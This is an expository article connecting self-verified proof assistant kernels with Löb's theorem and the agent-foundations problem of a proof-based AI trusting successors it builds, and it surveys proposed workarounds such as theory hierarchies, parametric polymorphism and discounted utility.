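# What self-verified proof assistant kernels show about self-trust in reasoning agents

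## Proof checkers, theories and agents that build successors

A proof assistant is software that lets people or AI systems write formal proofs and checks each step. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm long arguments, and engineers use them to show that a compiler or an operating system meets its specification. The kernel, or checker, is the part that accepts or rejects each proof. Every result depends on the kernel, which can have bugs like any other program. Researchers have therefore tried to verify kernels, and some have used the kernel's own proof assistant to do it.

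When a proof assistant's kernel is verified in its own logic, theorems of the logicians Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb limit what the proof can establish, because no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The same limit appears in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research on idealized reasoning machines, where researchers ask how a machine that relies on proofs could trust a successor it builds. Self-verified kernels are working software that faces a similar difficulty, so they are a natural place to look for evidence.

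### The untrusted prover and the trusted kernel

Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are large programs that offer convenient notation, automated search and tactics, which are commands that build a proof piece by piece. Most of this code is unverified. That matters little, because the code only has to produce a proof object, a complete formal proof stored as data, and the kernel then checks that object regardless of where it came from. According to the Rocq manual, users can therefore run complex plugins from outside developers without fear of bugs in them. This division of labor is called the de Bruijn criterion, after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn.

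The kernel checks a proof object the same way whether it came from a mathematician, a search procedure or a language model, but the source matters somewhat to the people using the kernel. Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For these, the guide recommends a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox and exports the proof object. Outside the sandbox, the tool replays the object through the kernel and compares the result with a separately written copy of the theorem statement. An earlier version of the guide lists assumptions that remain even then, including that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it correctly and that the sandbox is safe.

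HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), has a trusted kernel of about 400 lines, according to Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. Sozeau's *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) put Rocq's much bigger kernel at around 20,000 lines of OCaml plus 10,000 lines of C. In the HOL family, a theorem is a protected value inside the running program, and only a few trusted inference functions can create one. Lean and Rocq instead keep the proof object itself, which people can print, store and replay later, as Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* points out. An independent checker can then examine the same proof. Lean's official kernel is in C++, and programmers have written others in Rust and in Lean itself.

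### One proof from source text to acceptance

Take the statement that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. A user of Lean could prove it like this:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  exact And.right h
  exact And.left h
```

The first line states the theorem, with `Prop` marking A and B as propositions. The other lines are tactics. Lean's parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and then a component called the elaborator translates the tree into Lean's much simpler core language, running the tactics as it goes. `intro h` assumes A ∧ B and gives that assumption the name h. `apply And.intro` splits the goal B ∧ A into two smaller goals, B and then A. The two `exact` lines fill them with the right half and the left half of h. What comes out is the proof object:

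```
fun A B h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The kernel receives only the stated theorem and this expression, not the tactics. It works out what the expression proves, starting from the innermost parts. Since h is a proof of A ∧ B, `And.right h` is a proof of B and `And.left h` is a proof of A. `And.intro` joins these into a proof of B ∧ A. The whole expression is therefore a function that turns any proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B ∧ A. The kernel compares this with the stated theorem and, since they match, adds `swap` to its record of accepted declarations. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, identifies this comparison as the step that determines whether a claimed proof counts as a proof.

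Suppose a faulty tactic had put the two halves in the wrong order. The expression would then prove A ∧ B → A ∧ B, the comparison would fail, and the kernel would reject it. But if the user had also mistyped the theorem as A ∧ B → A ∧ B, the kernel would have accepted the faulty output, because it can confirm that a statement has a proof but can't check whether the statement is the one the user meant.

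### Types, computation and False

The kernel in this example is a type checker. In ordinary programming, a type is a kind of data, such as `Nat`, the type of natural numbers like 3. Dependent type theory, the family of theories behind Lean and Rocq, treats propositions as types too, and the members of a proposition are its proofs. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* explains that t is a proof of P exactly when t has type P, and that a proof of "A implies B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. Checking a proof is therefore the same task as checking that a program has its declared type.

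"Dependent" means that types can contain data. Lean's *The Type System* gives the example of a function that takes a number and returns the type of lists with exactly that many entries. To decide whether two such types agree, the checker has to compute. It replaces names with their definitions and applies functions to their arguments. An expression is in normal form when no such step remains. Proofs can also rely on computation alone. *Notes on Lean* proves 1 − 1 = 0 with the single word `rfl`, which uses the fact that everything equals itself. Lean accepts this proof because both sides reduce to 0, and rejects the same proof of 1 = 0.

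A theory has normalization if every well-typed term reaches a final form after finitely many steps. Strong normalization is the same property for every order of steps. Normalization matters partly because the checker has to finish. It also helps show that the theory has no proof of `False`, the type with no members, which represents a contradiction. "Not A" means A → `False`, and any statement follows from a proof of `False`, so a single such proof would make the whole system worthless. A short argument rules this out in a type theory with normalization and no added axioms. Any proof of `False` that rests on no assumptions would reduce to a final form that begins with a constructor, one of the basic ways of building a member of a type. Lean's *Truth* defines `False` as a proposition with no constructors, so no such proof exists.

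Circular definitions show how this could go wrong. If a user could define x, of type False, to be x itself, then x would have the right type and would never reduce to anything. Both systems prevent this by restricting recursion. Lean's elaborator rewrites recursive functions in terms of a few basic operations that always terminate. Lean still lacks full normalization in practice. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* says that specially written input can make the type checker run forever, though Lean's developers maintain that this does not affect logical soundness. Rocq's verifiers assume strong normalization, but a consistency proof for Lean has to be done another way.

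The last ingredient is the universe, a type whose members are types. `Nat`, for example, belongs to the universe `Type`. Lean's *Universes* explains that `Type` cannot belong to itself, because that would allow Girard's paradox, a relative of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves, and so a proof of False. The theories behind Rocq and Lean therefore have an endless series of universes, each belonging to the next. Each universe makes the theory stronger, so counting them gives a concrete measure of the extra strength that self-verification requires. Sozeau notes that, because of Gödel's theorem, a consistency proof for a version with n universes has to take place in a version with n + 1.

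### What it takes to trust a checker

A theory, T, is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules. Peano arithmetic is a standard example, with axioms for zero, counting, addition, multiplication and induction. The notation □φ means that φ has a proof in T, so □(1 + 1 = 2) holds for Peano arithmetic. When more than one theory is involved, a subscript on the box identifies the theory. □φ is itself a mathematical statement, because it means only that a certain finite arrangement of symbols exists. A theory can therefore contain theorems about its own proofs.

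Consistency is the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction, written ¬□False. A single added axiom can make a theory inconsistent. Lean lets users declare axioms, and if a user declares in one line that False has a member, Lean accepts a proof of 1 = 0. The kernel is still working correctly, because 1 = 0 follows from the user's axioms.

Checker correctness is a different claim, that whatever the program accepts is derivable in the theory it implements. A kernel that omitted the final comparison with the stated theorem would be incorrect, since it would accept the botched version of `swap` as a proof of B ∧ A from A ∧ B. A correct kernel for an inconsistent theory would still accept a proof of every statement. Harrison therefore set separate goals of verifying that the logic of HOL is correct and that the OCaml code implements it. Sozeau similarly distinguishes a trusted theory base from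 a trusted code base.

The reflection principle, also called soundness, is the claim that if φ is provable, then φ is true, or □φ → φ. For example, let φ be the statement that a certain program never overwrites a certain file. Someone who accepts the principle and learns that a proof of φ exists can rely on φ without reading the proof. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) observe in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* that when φ is False, the principle amounts to consistency. In general, the principle is stronger than consistency. If a theory about a computer room includes the axiom that two copies of a backup exist when there is only one, the theory can be consistent and still prove something false.

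Put together, these definitions give the two steps that lead from a program's output to a fact:

program accepts a proof of φ ⟹ □φ ⟹ φ

If a checker is correct, it accepts a proof of φ only when φ is provable in its theory. Concluding that φ is true also requires reflection, the principle that if the theory proves φ, then φ is true. Gödel's and Löb's theorems show that a consistent theory cannot prove this principle for any φ that it cannot already prove. They don't rule out proving the checker correct, which is why a kernel's correctness can have a proof in the kernel's own logic.

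### A machine that acts only on proofs

Suppose a machine takes an action only after it finds a proof in T that the action is safe. It could achieve more by building a faster machine, and it has a design for one that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Before building this successor, it must prove in T that doing so is safe.

The first machine cannot check the successor's future actions one at a time, because the successor will meet situations that the first machine has not foreseen. If every decision had to be worked out in advance, there would be little point in building a successor. From the successor's design, the first machine can prove that the successor will take an action b only if □(b is safe). To conclude from this that b is safe, it needs the reflection principle for T. It could check a proof that the successor had already found, but it also has to trust, as a class,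 proofs that nobody has found yet. Löb's theorem blocks this, because a consistent theory of the usual kind proves □φ → φ only for those φ that it can prove anyway.

The Löbian obstacle is that an agent cannot prove that the conclusions of a successor using the same theory are true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied it through agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which build similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The definition on LessWrong, a web forum for this kind of research, explicitly idealizes the agents as reasoning in a deterministic logical system and all sharing the same axioms. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of deterministic logic, though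 Armstrong did not show that such agents would trust their successors.

Fallenstein and Kumar describe an operating system that falls between a kernel and an agent. It must never overwrite a certain file, but it can replace itself with an updated version. A simple safeguard would be to require a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement, and to check that the update leaves the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, unchanged. To verify this arrangement, an engineer needs to know that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. With this safeguard, the engineer has to establish these two arrows, checker correctness and reflection, only once. If updates may also change the replacement mechanism, reflection has to work again at each new version, which is much harder to arrange.

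That overlap is the main reason people compare the agent problem with kernels verified in their own logic. In both, a reasoning system has to support a claim about a system that reasons by the same rules. Fallenstein and Kumar's work also had a practical motive. *New paper* (2015), which announced the work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied self-modifying agents, noted that people had done relatively little hands-on work on modeling verification systems inside themselves. Fallenstein worried that researchers who worked only on the mathematical theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. The project supported this concern to some extent, since the most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of statements that apply to many types at once, and earlier theoretical work had not made that obvious.

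One limit of the comparison is that a kernel has no goals and takes no actions. Lean's developers say its kernel "does nothing other than check proof terms". It is given a statement and a candidate proof, and a wrong answer does harm only if a person or another program relies on it. An agent has to choose which statements to prove, and those statements concern the effects of its own actions, so its theory has to be right about the world as well as about mathematics.

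## What Löb's theorem forbids a self-trusting agent

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent, within a theory, to its own provability. Gödel had built a sentence equivalent to its own *un*provability and shown that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes it. Henkin wanted to know what happens in the opposite case. In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (2024), Bailitis recounts that Georg Kreisel showed a year later that the answer depends on how one defines provability. Löb settled the question for the standard definition in 1955: the theory proves Henkin's sentence. The argument gave a more general result, which is Löb's theorem:

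If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves that every statement implies φ. For example, Peano arithmetic proves □(1 + 1 = 2) → 1 + 1 = 2 because it proves 1 + 1 = 2.

### The proof

The notation T ⊢ φ means that φ has a proof in T. This is a statement about T, whereas □φ is a sentence in T's own language. To express □φ in arithmetic, logicians assign a number to every formula and every proof, so that □φ becomes the claim that a number with a certain property exists. Löb's theorem holds whenever this claim meets three requirements, the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published an early version in 1939, and Löb simplified it:

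- Necessitation: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- Distributivity: T ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- Internal necessitation: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Necessitation holds because a proof is finite, and T can carry out the finite calculation that checks it. Distributivity holds because a proof of φ → χ and a proof of φ combine into a proof of χ, and T can prove that this always works. Internal necessitation, which is necessitation turned into a theorem of T, is the hardest to establish. In *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2015), Paulson warns that it does not follow from necessitation. Its derivation can assume only that some proof exists, whereas necessitation starts from an actual proof with steps to check.

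The proof also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which the diagonal lemma provides. For any property F that T can express, there is a sentence ψ such that T ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝), where ⌜ψ⌝ is the number of ψ. To construct ψ, let e be the function that takes the number of a formula θ(x) and returns the number of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence formed by inserting the formula's own number into it. Let β(x) be F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). Then ψ is equivalent to F(e(⌜β⌝)), and since e(⌜β⌝) is the number of ψ, this is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝). *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) gives a general form of this construction.

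For Löb's theorem, F(x) is "if the sentence with number x is provable, then φ". The resulting ψ is roughly "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Now assume T ⊢ □φ → φ. Each line below is then a theorem of T:

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | line 1, left to right, by necessitation |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | line 2, by distributivity |
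| 4 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | distributivity |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | internal necessitation |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □ψ → φ | line 7 and the assumption □φ → φ |
| 9 | ψ | line 8 and line 1, right to left |
| 10 | □ψ | line 9, by necessitation |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

The proof uses the assumption only at line 8. Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ, including false ones, so T always proves that if ψ is provable, then φ is provable. The assumption takes the step from "φ is provable" to "φ", so T proves that if ψ is provable, then φ. This statement is equivalent to ψ by construction, so T proves ψ, then proves that ψ is provable, and therefore proves φ.

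Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is False. The consistency claim ¬□False is equivalent to □False → False, so if T proves its own consistency, then by Löb's theorem T proves False. A consistent theory that meets the conditions therefore can't prove its own consistency.

Whenever a sound theory T proves □φ, it also proves φ, which can make □φ → φ seem obvious. But that is a fact about T that a person establishes from outside. For □φ → φ to be a theorem of T, φ must be derivable from T plus the extra assumption □φ, and the derivability conditions provide no way to derive it. If □ meant "true" instead of "provable", all three conditions and □φ → φ would hold automatically, and the table would prove every sentence. Bailitis uses this variant to derive Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

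### What the machine-checked version covers

Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, checked the theorem by machine. Their proof applies to any theory T that has the diagonal lemma and a provability predicate (a formula that plays the role of □) satisfying the three derivability conditions. They distinguish external predicates from internal ones. An external predicate only requires that T prove "φ is provable" exactly when T proves φ. Löb's theorem needs an internal predicate, for which T can also prove the deduction rules, as the derivability conditions require.

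An example by the logician Andrzej Mostowski shows why. Take the ordinary predicate "x has a proof" and change it to "x has a proof and x is not the sentence False". If T is consistent, the same sentences qualify as before, since False had no proof. But T can immediately prove that False does not qualify, because the definition excludes it. Gödel's second theorem fails for this predicate because the predicate does not satisfy the distributivity condition, since φ and φ → False could both qualify but False never can.

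Mostowski's predicate does not help an agent trust itself. For every sentence φ other than False, T proves that this predicate and the ordinary one agree, so by Löb's theorem T still cannot prove □φ → φ unless it already proves φ. The way consistency is stated also matters. Gödel originally stated it as the claim that *some* formula has no proof, and *A note on derivability conditions* (Kurahashi, 2019) shows that Löb's conditions alone are not enough to make that version unprovable.

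The Rocq proof takes the derivability conditions as hypotheses, so someone still has to supply a concrete predicate that meets them. Bailitis and colleagues defined a candidate in Peano arithmetic extended with built-in operations on lists, since a proof is a list of formulas. They proved necessitation and distributivity for it and left internal necessitation for later. For the diagonal lemma, they assumed a version of Church's thesis, an axiom under which every function on the natural numbers has an arithmetic formula that represents it. In the slides for their 2025 talk, they explain why this axiom is not enough to prove internal necessitation. It gives a formula for the function that adds one, and T can prove that the formula is right for each particular number, but not that it is right for all numbers. Similarly, the parent agent can check its child's proofs one at a time but cannot vouch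 for them in general.

A complete version exists in Isabelle, another proof assistant. Paulson had already built a predicate that satisfies all three conditions, for a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic. Bailitis's *Löb's Theorem* (2024) adds a proof of the theorem in about 100 lines with no extra axioms, and the proof follows the table above almost line for line. For arithmetic, Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) reports a full proof of Gödel's second theorem in Lean. The proof covers the standard predicate of every consistent arithmetic theory that has suitably definable axioms and is at least as strong as IΣ₁, a fragment of Peano arithmetic with restricted induction. For dependent type theory, Bailitis credits Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein with a machine-checked proof of Löb's theorem in the proof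 assistant Agda.

### The parent's argument for its child

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff apply the theorem to a parent agent that considers building a child. Both use the theory T, and both act only on proofs. Let G be the sentence that the agents reach their goal, and for each action open to the child, let b be the sentence that the child takes it. The child takes an action only if it has found a proof in T of b → G. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also allow actions that change nothing of importance, which does not affect the argument.) Before the parent builds the child, it has to prove b → G for every b. It would like to reason as follows:

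| Step | Statement, for every action b | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A | b → □(b → G) | the child's source code |
| B | □(b → G) → (b → G) | reflection |
| C | b → (b → G) | steps A and B |
| D | b → G | step C |

The parent can establish step A by reading the child's code, and step D follows from step C by elementary logic. The argument therefore depends on step B, which is the reflection principle for the sentence b → G. By Löb's theorem, if T proves step B for some action, then T also proves b → G for that action. So the parent can prove step B only where it could have reached step D without it.

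Suppose G requires a certain file to survive, and b is the sentence that the child overwrites the file. To get step B for this action, the parent has to prove b → G in some other way, such as by showing that the child will never overwrite the file. The parent may manage this for a simple child, but not for one that will meet situations the parent has not foreseen.

A designer might add step B as an axiom for every b, with □ referring to the enlarged theory. The diagonal lemma makes such a theory possible. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory then proves b → G for every action. Since the child uses the same theory, every action, including overwriting the file, passes its safety test.

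In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares reach the same impasse with a more detailed agent. The agent has a default action and an untrusted component that may suggest a better one. It follows a suggestion only if given a proof that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. To approve a successor with the same design, the agent needs to know that any such inequality the successor proves is true. If the agent's theory proves this about itself, Löb's theorem implies that the theory also proves every such inequality. Every possible action would then be at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

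Fallenstein and Soares argue that the problem is more than an artifact of formal logic, using an example called the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed at some point and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. Both outcomes are fine, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every later moment, so it never presses the button. The reasoning requires only that the agent trust its future self's arguments, whatever form they take. An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify that trust, so it presses the button. In this case the Löbian obstacle keeps the agent from accepting a bad argument, and any remedy has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

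### Accepted, consistent and true

In the parent's argument, step A depends on checker correctness, and step B is reflection. Löb's and Gödel's theorems affect these two claims and consistency differently:

| Claim | In symbols | Can T prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checker correctness: accepted implies provable | (program accepts a proof of φ) → □φ | Löb's and Gödel's theorems do not prevent it |
| Consistency: no proof of False exists | ¬□False | Not if T is consistent |
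| Reflection: provable implies true | □φ → φ | Only for φ that T already proves |

Löb's theorem doesn't forbid proving a checker correct, because a correctness theorem shows only that φ is provable (□φ) when the checker accepts a proof of it. Löb's theorem applies when a theory proves that φ holds if it is provable. A correctness theorem is about a program and finite strings of symbols, so proving it doesn't require a theory stronger than the one the program checks. Peano arithmetic can prove that a suitable checker for ZFC accepts only valid ZFC proofs, even though ZFC is far stronger. The correctness theorem for Rocq's checker is a claim of this kind, but it assumes normalization.

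A kernel's users would probably be even happier to know that the program will never accept a proof of False. If T also proves that the program accepts every valid proof, this statement is equivalent to the consistency of T, and a consistent T can't prove it. If T doesn't prove that the program accepts every valid proof, the statement can be easy to prove but of little use. A checker that rejects everything is correct by definition, and T can easily prove that it never accepts a proof of False.

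Users of a self-verified kernel therefore need some other reason to believe its theory, such as a proof in a stronger theory or long experience with the axioms.

Consistency is also weaker than reflection in a way that matters for agents. Suppose T is consistent and proves that a program never overwrites a file. If the program did overwrite it, a finite computation would show this, and T could verify that computation. T would then prove a contradiction, so consistency guarantees that any claim of this form that T proves is true. But a consistent theory can prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it remains consistent with the added axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The new theory proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will eventually succeed, which is false.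 An agent that knew only that its successor's theory was consistent could therefore rely on the successor's proofs that a failure will never happen, but not on its proofs that a task will eventually be completed.

### Why a limit on proof length does not help

The argument so far assumes that □φ covers proofs of every length, but real machines cannot search through all of them. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters. A parent whose child can only read short proofs might need only □ₖφ → φ, which is weaker than □φ → φ. Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem that mostly rules out using this weaker principle to avoid the original theorem.

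Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, for example that a child with setting k acts safely, and let f(k) be the limit on proof length that goes with that setting. Suppose f grows fast enough, in a sense explained below. The theorem is that if

T ⊢ for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

then there is some threshold above which T proves p(k) outright, for all k at once. A general proof that the child's short proofs are trustworthy is therefore available only if T can prove, without relying on them, that the child is safe at every sufficiently high setting.

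The growth requirement is mild. It depends on how long a proof must be to show that some n-character proof exists. Critch expects this length to be roughly proportional to n in practical theorem provers. If so, f(k) only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because a proof about the number k has to include k written out, which takes about 30 binary digits when k is a billion. Any useful search limit would be much larger than that.

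Critch's proof repeats the eleven lines above while counting characters. The self-referential sentence becomes ψ(k) ↔ (□_g(k) ψ(k) → p(k)), where the length limit g(k) grows faster than log k but stays well below f(k). Combining two proofs by distributivity gives a proof whose length is the sum of their lengths plus a constant. Internal necessitation expands a proof into a longer proof that the first one exists. For large enough k, the total length stays below f(k), so the assumption applies as it did at line 8.

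The case where p(k) is False makes the result easier to believe. The assumption is that, for every k, no proof of False has f(k) characters or fewer. Since f(k) grows without limit, this covers proofs of every length, so the supposedly weaker principle is the same as assuming consistency.

Critch also used the theorem to predict the behavior of programs with finite resources. FairBot plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. It can read its opponent's source code, and it cooperates if it finds a proof of limited length that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other once the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists failed to give a correct argument for the outcome.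 If p(k) is the statement that the copies cooperate, then □ₖp(k) → p(k) follows from FairBot's code, because finding the proof makes it cooperate. The bounded theorem then yields p(k). Nothing in the child's code guarantees such an implication for the parent, because a proof that an action reaches G does not make the action reach G.

For any fixed k and φ, T proves □ₖφ → φ, because there are only finitely many texts of k characters or fewer. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and otherwise T proves ¬□ₖφ by a check of every text. With 100 symbols and a limit of 1,000 characters, there are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ texts to check. Shorter arguments exist for some theories, but each covers only a single limit. A parent could use such an argument to approve a child whose limit never changes. If the child is supposed to build a successor with a higher limit, and so on indefinitely, the parent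 needs the statement for all limits together, and Critch's theorem applies again.

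## Workarounds proved on paper for agents

The parent's argument for its child fails because it needs the reflection principle for the theory that both agents use. Researchers have tried changing almost every other part of the argument, including the child's theory, the goal, the rule for acting and the demand for certainty. Several of these changes do what their inventors intended, but all have drawbacks.

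### Successors with weaker theories

Löb's theorem stops a theory from proving reflection for itself, but a theory can prove reflection for a weaker one. The simplest remedy, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss, is to give each child a weaker theory than its parent. Fallenstein and Soares build the theories up from ZFC:

- T₀ is ZFC.
- Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the axiom □ₙφ → φ for every φ, where □ₙ means provability in Tₙ.

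All these theories are consistent if there is an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a model of ZFC. Set theorists usually make the same assumption to prove ZFC consistent.

An agent that uses T₇ can approve a child that uses T₆, because step B of the parent's argument is then an axiom. The child can approve a grandchild with T₅, and so on down to T₀, which has no reflection axioms. An agent at level k can therefore approve at most k generations. Even an agent whose theory combines all the finite levels has to pick one of them for its child, which leaves a finite number of generations after that. Consistency proofs for type theories use up universes in a similar way.

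Each generation also loses theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree that grows new branches after each cut. The player always wins eventually. Peano arithmetic proves this for each particular starting height, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it cannot prove the statement for all heights. A stronger theory, Peano arithmetic plus reflection for Peano arithmetic, can prove it. If a parent with the stronger theory builds a child that uses Peano arithmetic alone, the child cannot prove that the player wins from every height, although its parent can.

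Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also tried reversing the order, so that T₀ has reflection for T₁, T₁ has it for T₂, and so on forever. In its plain form this is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their indices, so T₀ can prove that any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ if every index goes up by one. Reflection for T₁ then gives T₀ reflection for itself, which by Löb's theorem no consistent theory of this kind can have.

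They repaired the sequence by attaching a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the claim that n is not the number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. The new axiom of Tₙ is

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

For each n, a finite check establishes ψ(n), so every agent in the chain can approve the next. But if the base theory is Peano arithmetic, T₀ cannot prove ψ(n) for all n, which it would need to raise all the indices in a proof. The resulting theories are consistent if ZF is. If T₀ contained a contradiction, the first false line in the proof of that contradiction would have to be one of the new axioms, so ψ(0) would be true and T₁ would prove something false. Repeating the argument for T₁, T₂ and so on gives ψ(n) for every n, so ZF is consistent. A contradiction in T₀ would therefore let a theory slightly stronger than Peano arithmetic formalize this argument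 and prove ZF consistent, which it is too weak to do.

This construction lets an unlimited chain of agents share a minimum level of strength, but it introduces a strange false belief that ZF is inconsistent. T₀ proves this because it can prove that a contradiction would follow if ψ(n) held for every n. An agent with this theory would expect a search for a contradiction in ZF to succeed eventually.

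### Trust that depends on a counter

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, parametric polymorphism, keeps one theory for every generation. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for some natural number, and the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

Here □ means provability in the enlarged theory itself. If φ does not mention κ, the axiom amounts to ordinary reflection, provided that κ > 0. The theory cannot prove that κ > 0, so Löb's theorem does not apply.

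The consistency proof is a short induction that assumes the original theory proves only true statements about numbers. When κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially, so every theorem of the enlarged theory is true. If every theorem is true when κ is n, then the axiom also holds when κ is n + 1, because there it requires only that theorems be true at n. Every theorem is therefore true whatever the value of κ.

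To make use of this, the goal has to change from "the world stays safe" to "the world stays safe for the next κ steps". Suppose the parent acts at step 0 and the child at step 1. The child takes an action only if it has a proof that the world will then stay safe for κ steps, starting from step 1. If κ > 0, the parent can conclude that the world will stay safe for κ − 1 steps from step 1. The parent can check step 0 itself, which brings the total back to κ steps. If κ = 0, the goal covers no steps, so there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve a child with the same theory and the same form of goal. Because the theorems hold for every κ, a person outside the system can go further and conclude that the world stays safe for any number of steps.

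The agent itself cannot draw that conclusion. In the discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a 2014 post by the LessWrong user Squark, MIRI researcher So8res explained that such an agent thinks its successors might be inconsistent after κ steps, but builds them anyway because it does not care about the world after that point. The goal must also break down into individual time steps, which excludes goals such as doing something eventually, with no deadline.

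Squark's variant removes κ from the goal and gives the agent an oracle that always answers yes when asked whether κ > n. The agent may then act on proofs that assume κ > n. It still takes κ to be an ordinary finite number, so it expects the chain of successors to end. Squark tried to fix this by letting κ stand for an infinite ordinal, a number that continues the count past the finite numbers, but later found an error. The proof subtracts one from the ordinal, and some ordinals, such as the first infinite one, have no immediate predecessor.

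*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) handles the horizon more simply, by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a bounded number of steps. Löb's theorem allows this when the limit on steps is fixed, but Critch's bounded version of the theorem still rules it out when the limit keeps growing. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) puts the bounded version on a firmer basis by proving that the work needed to confirm a proof grows at most polynomially with the proof's length, where Critch had assumed that it grows proportionally.

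### How unlimited trust leads to postponement

Agents also need a limit on trust because of the procrastination paradox, in which an agent never presses a button that it wants pressed. Fallenstein and Soares trace the paradox to reflection in a model where pressing the button is the agent's default. If the agent's theory includes full reflection for itself, it can reason as follows:

1. Pressing the button now is worth 1.
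2. Waiting is worth whatever the agent's choice at the next step is worth.
3. At the next step, the agent will either press the button, which is worth 1, or do something that it has proved to be worth at least 1.
4. By reflection, anything that it has proved to be worth at least 1 really is.
5. Waiting is therefore worth at least 1, so the agent may wait.

Since the agent can repeat this proof forever, step 2 only equates the value of waiting with itself. Each promise depends on a later one, and no step requires anyone to keep any of them.

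The remedy is to restrict which statements the agent trusts. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements. Each theory has reflection for the next one, but only for statements that something holds for every number ℓ, where a computation can check each case. One such case is "Up to time ℓ, the AI does not destroy the world." Because the sequence is infinite, an agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites. No finite wait can refute "Someone eventually presses the button," the claim that caused the trouble, so it does not have the right form and the agent's trust does not extend to it.

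Fallenstein and Soares adapt this result to agents that maximize utility, by discounting future utility. Suppose the agent earns 1/2 of a point if the button is down in the first step, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. If the button is still up after ten steps, the agent can earn at most 1/1024 of a point. A finite calculation can therefore detect that an agent has waited too long. If utilities and discounts are computable, "this action is at least as good as the default" becomes a claim about every pair of cutoff times, which has the form that Fallenstein's theories can trust.

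So8res raised the same paradox against Squark's oracle. Squark agreed that the agents were vulnerable but thought the problem was mild, because it disappears for goals where any failure shows up after finitely many steps. A designer can usually meet that condition by adding a deadline. So8res also mentioned an extension of the κ construction that lets an agent delay choosing its deadline for a while, although some goals remain hard to express.

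These difficulties also affect Gödel machines, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as programs that rewrite themselves once they prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares describe a Gödel machine as an agent whose default is to continue as a Gödel machine. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that its future self will find a contradiction and use it to approve some arbitrary policy, which might happen to be the best one. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) instead derives limits on agents that verify their own modifications from Kleene's recursion theorem, which allows a program to refer to its own code. These limits come from computability theory, so adding axioms to the agent's theory would not remove them.

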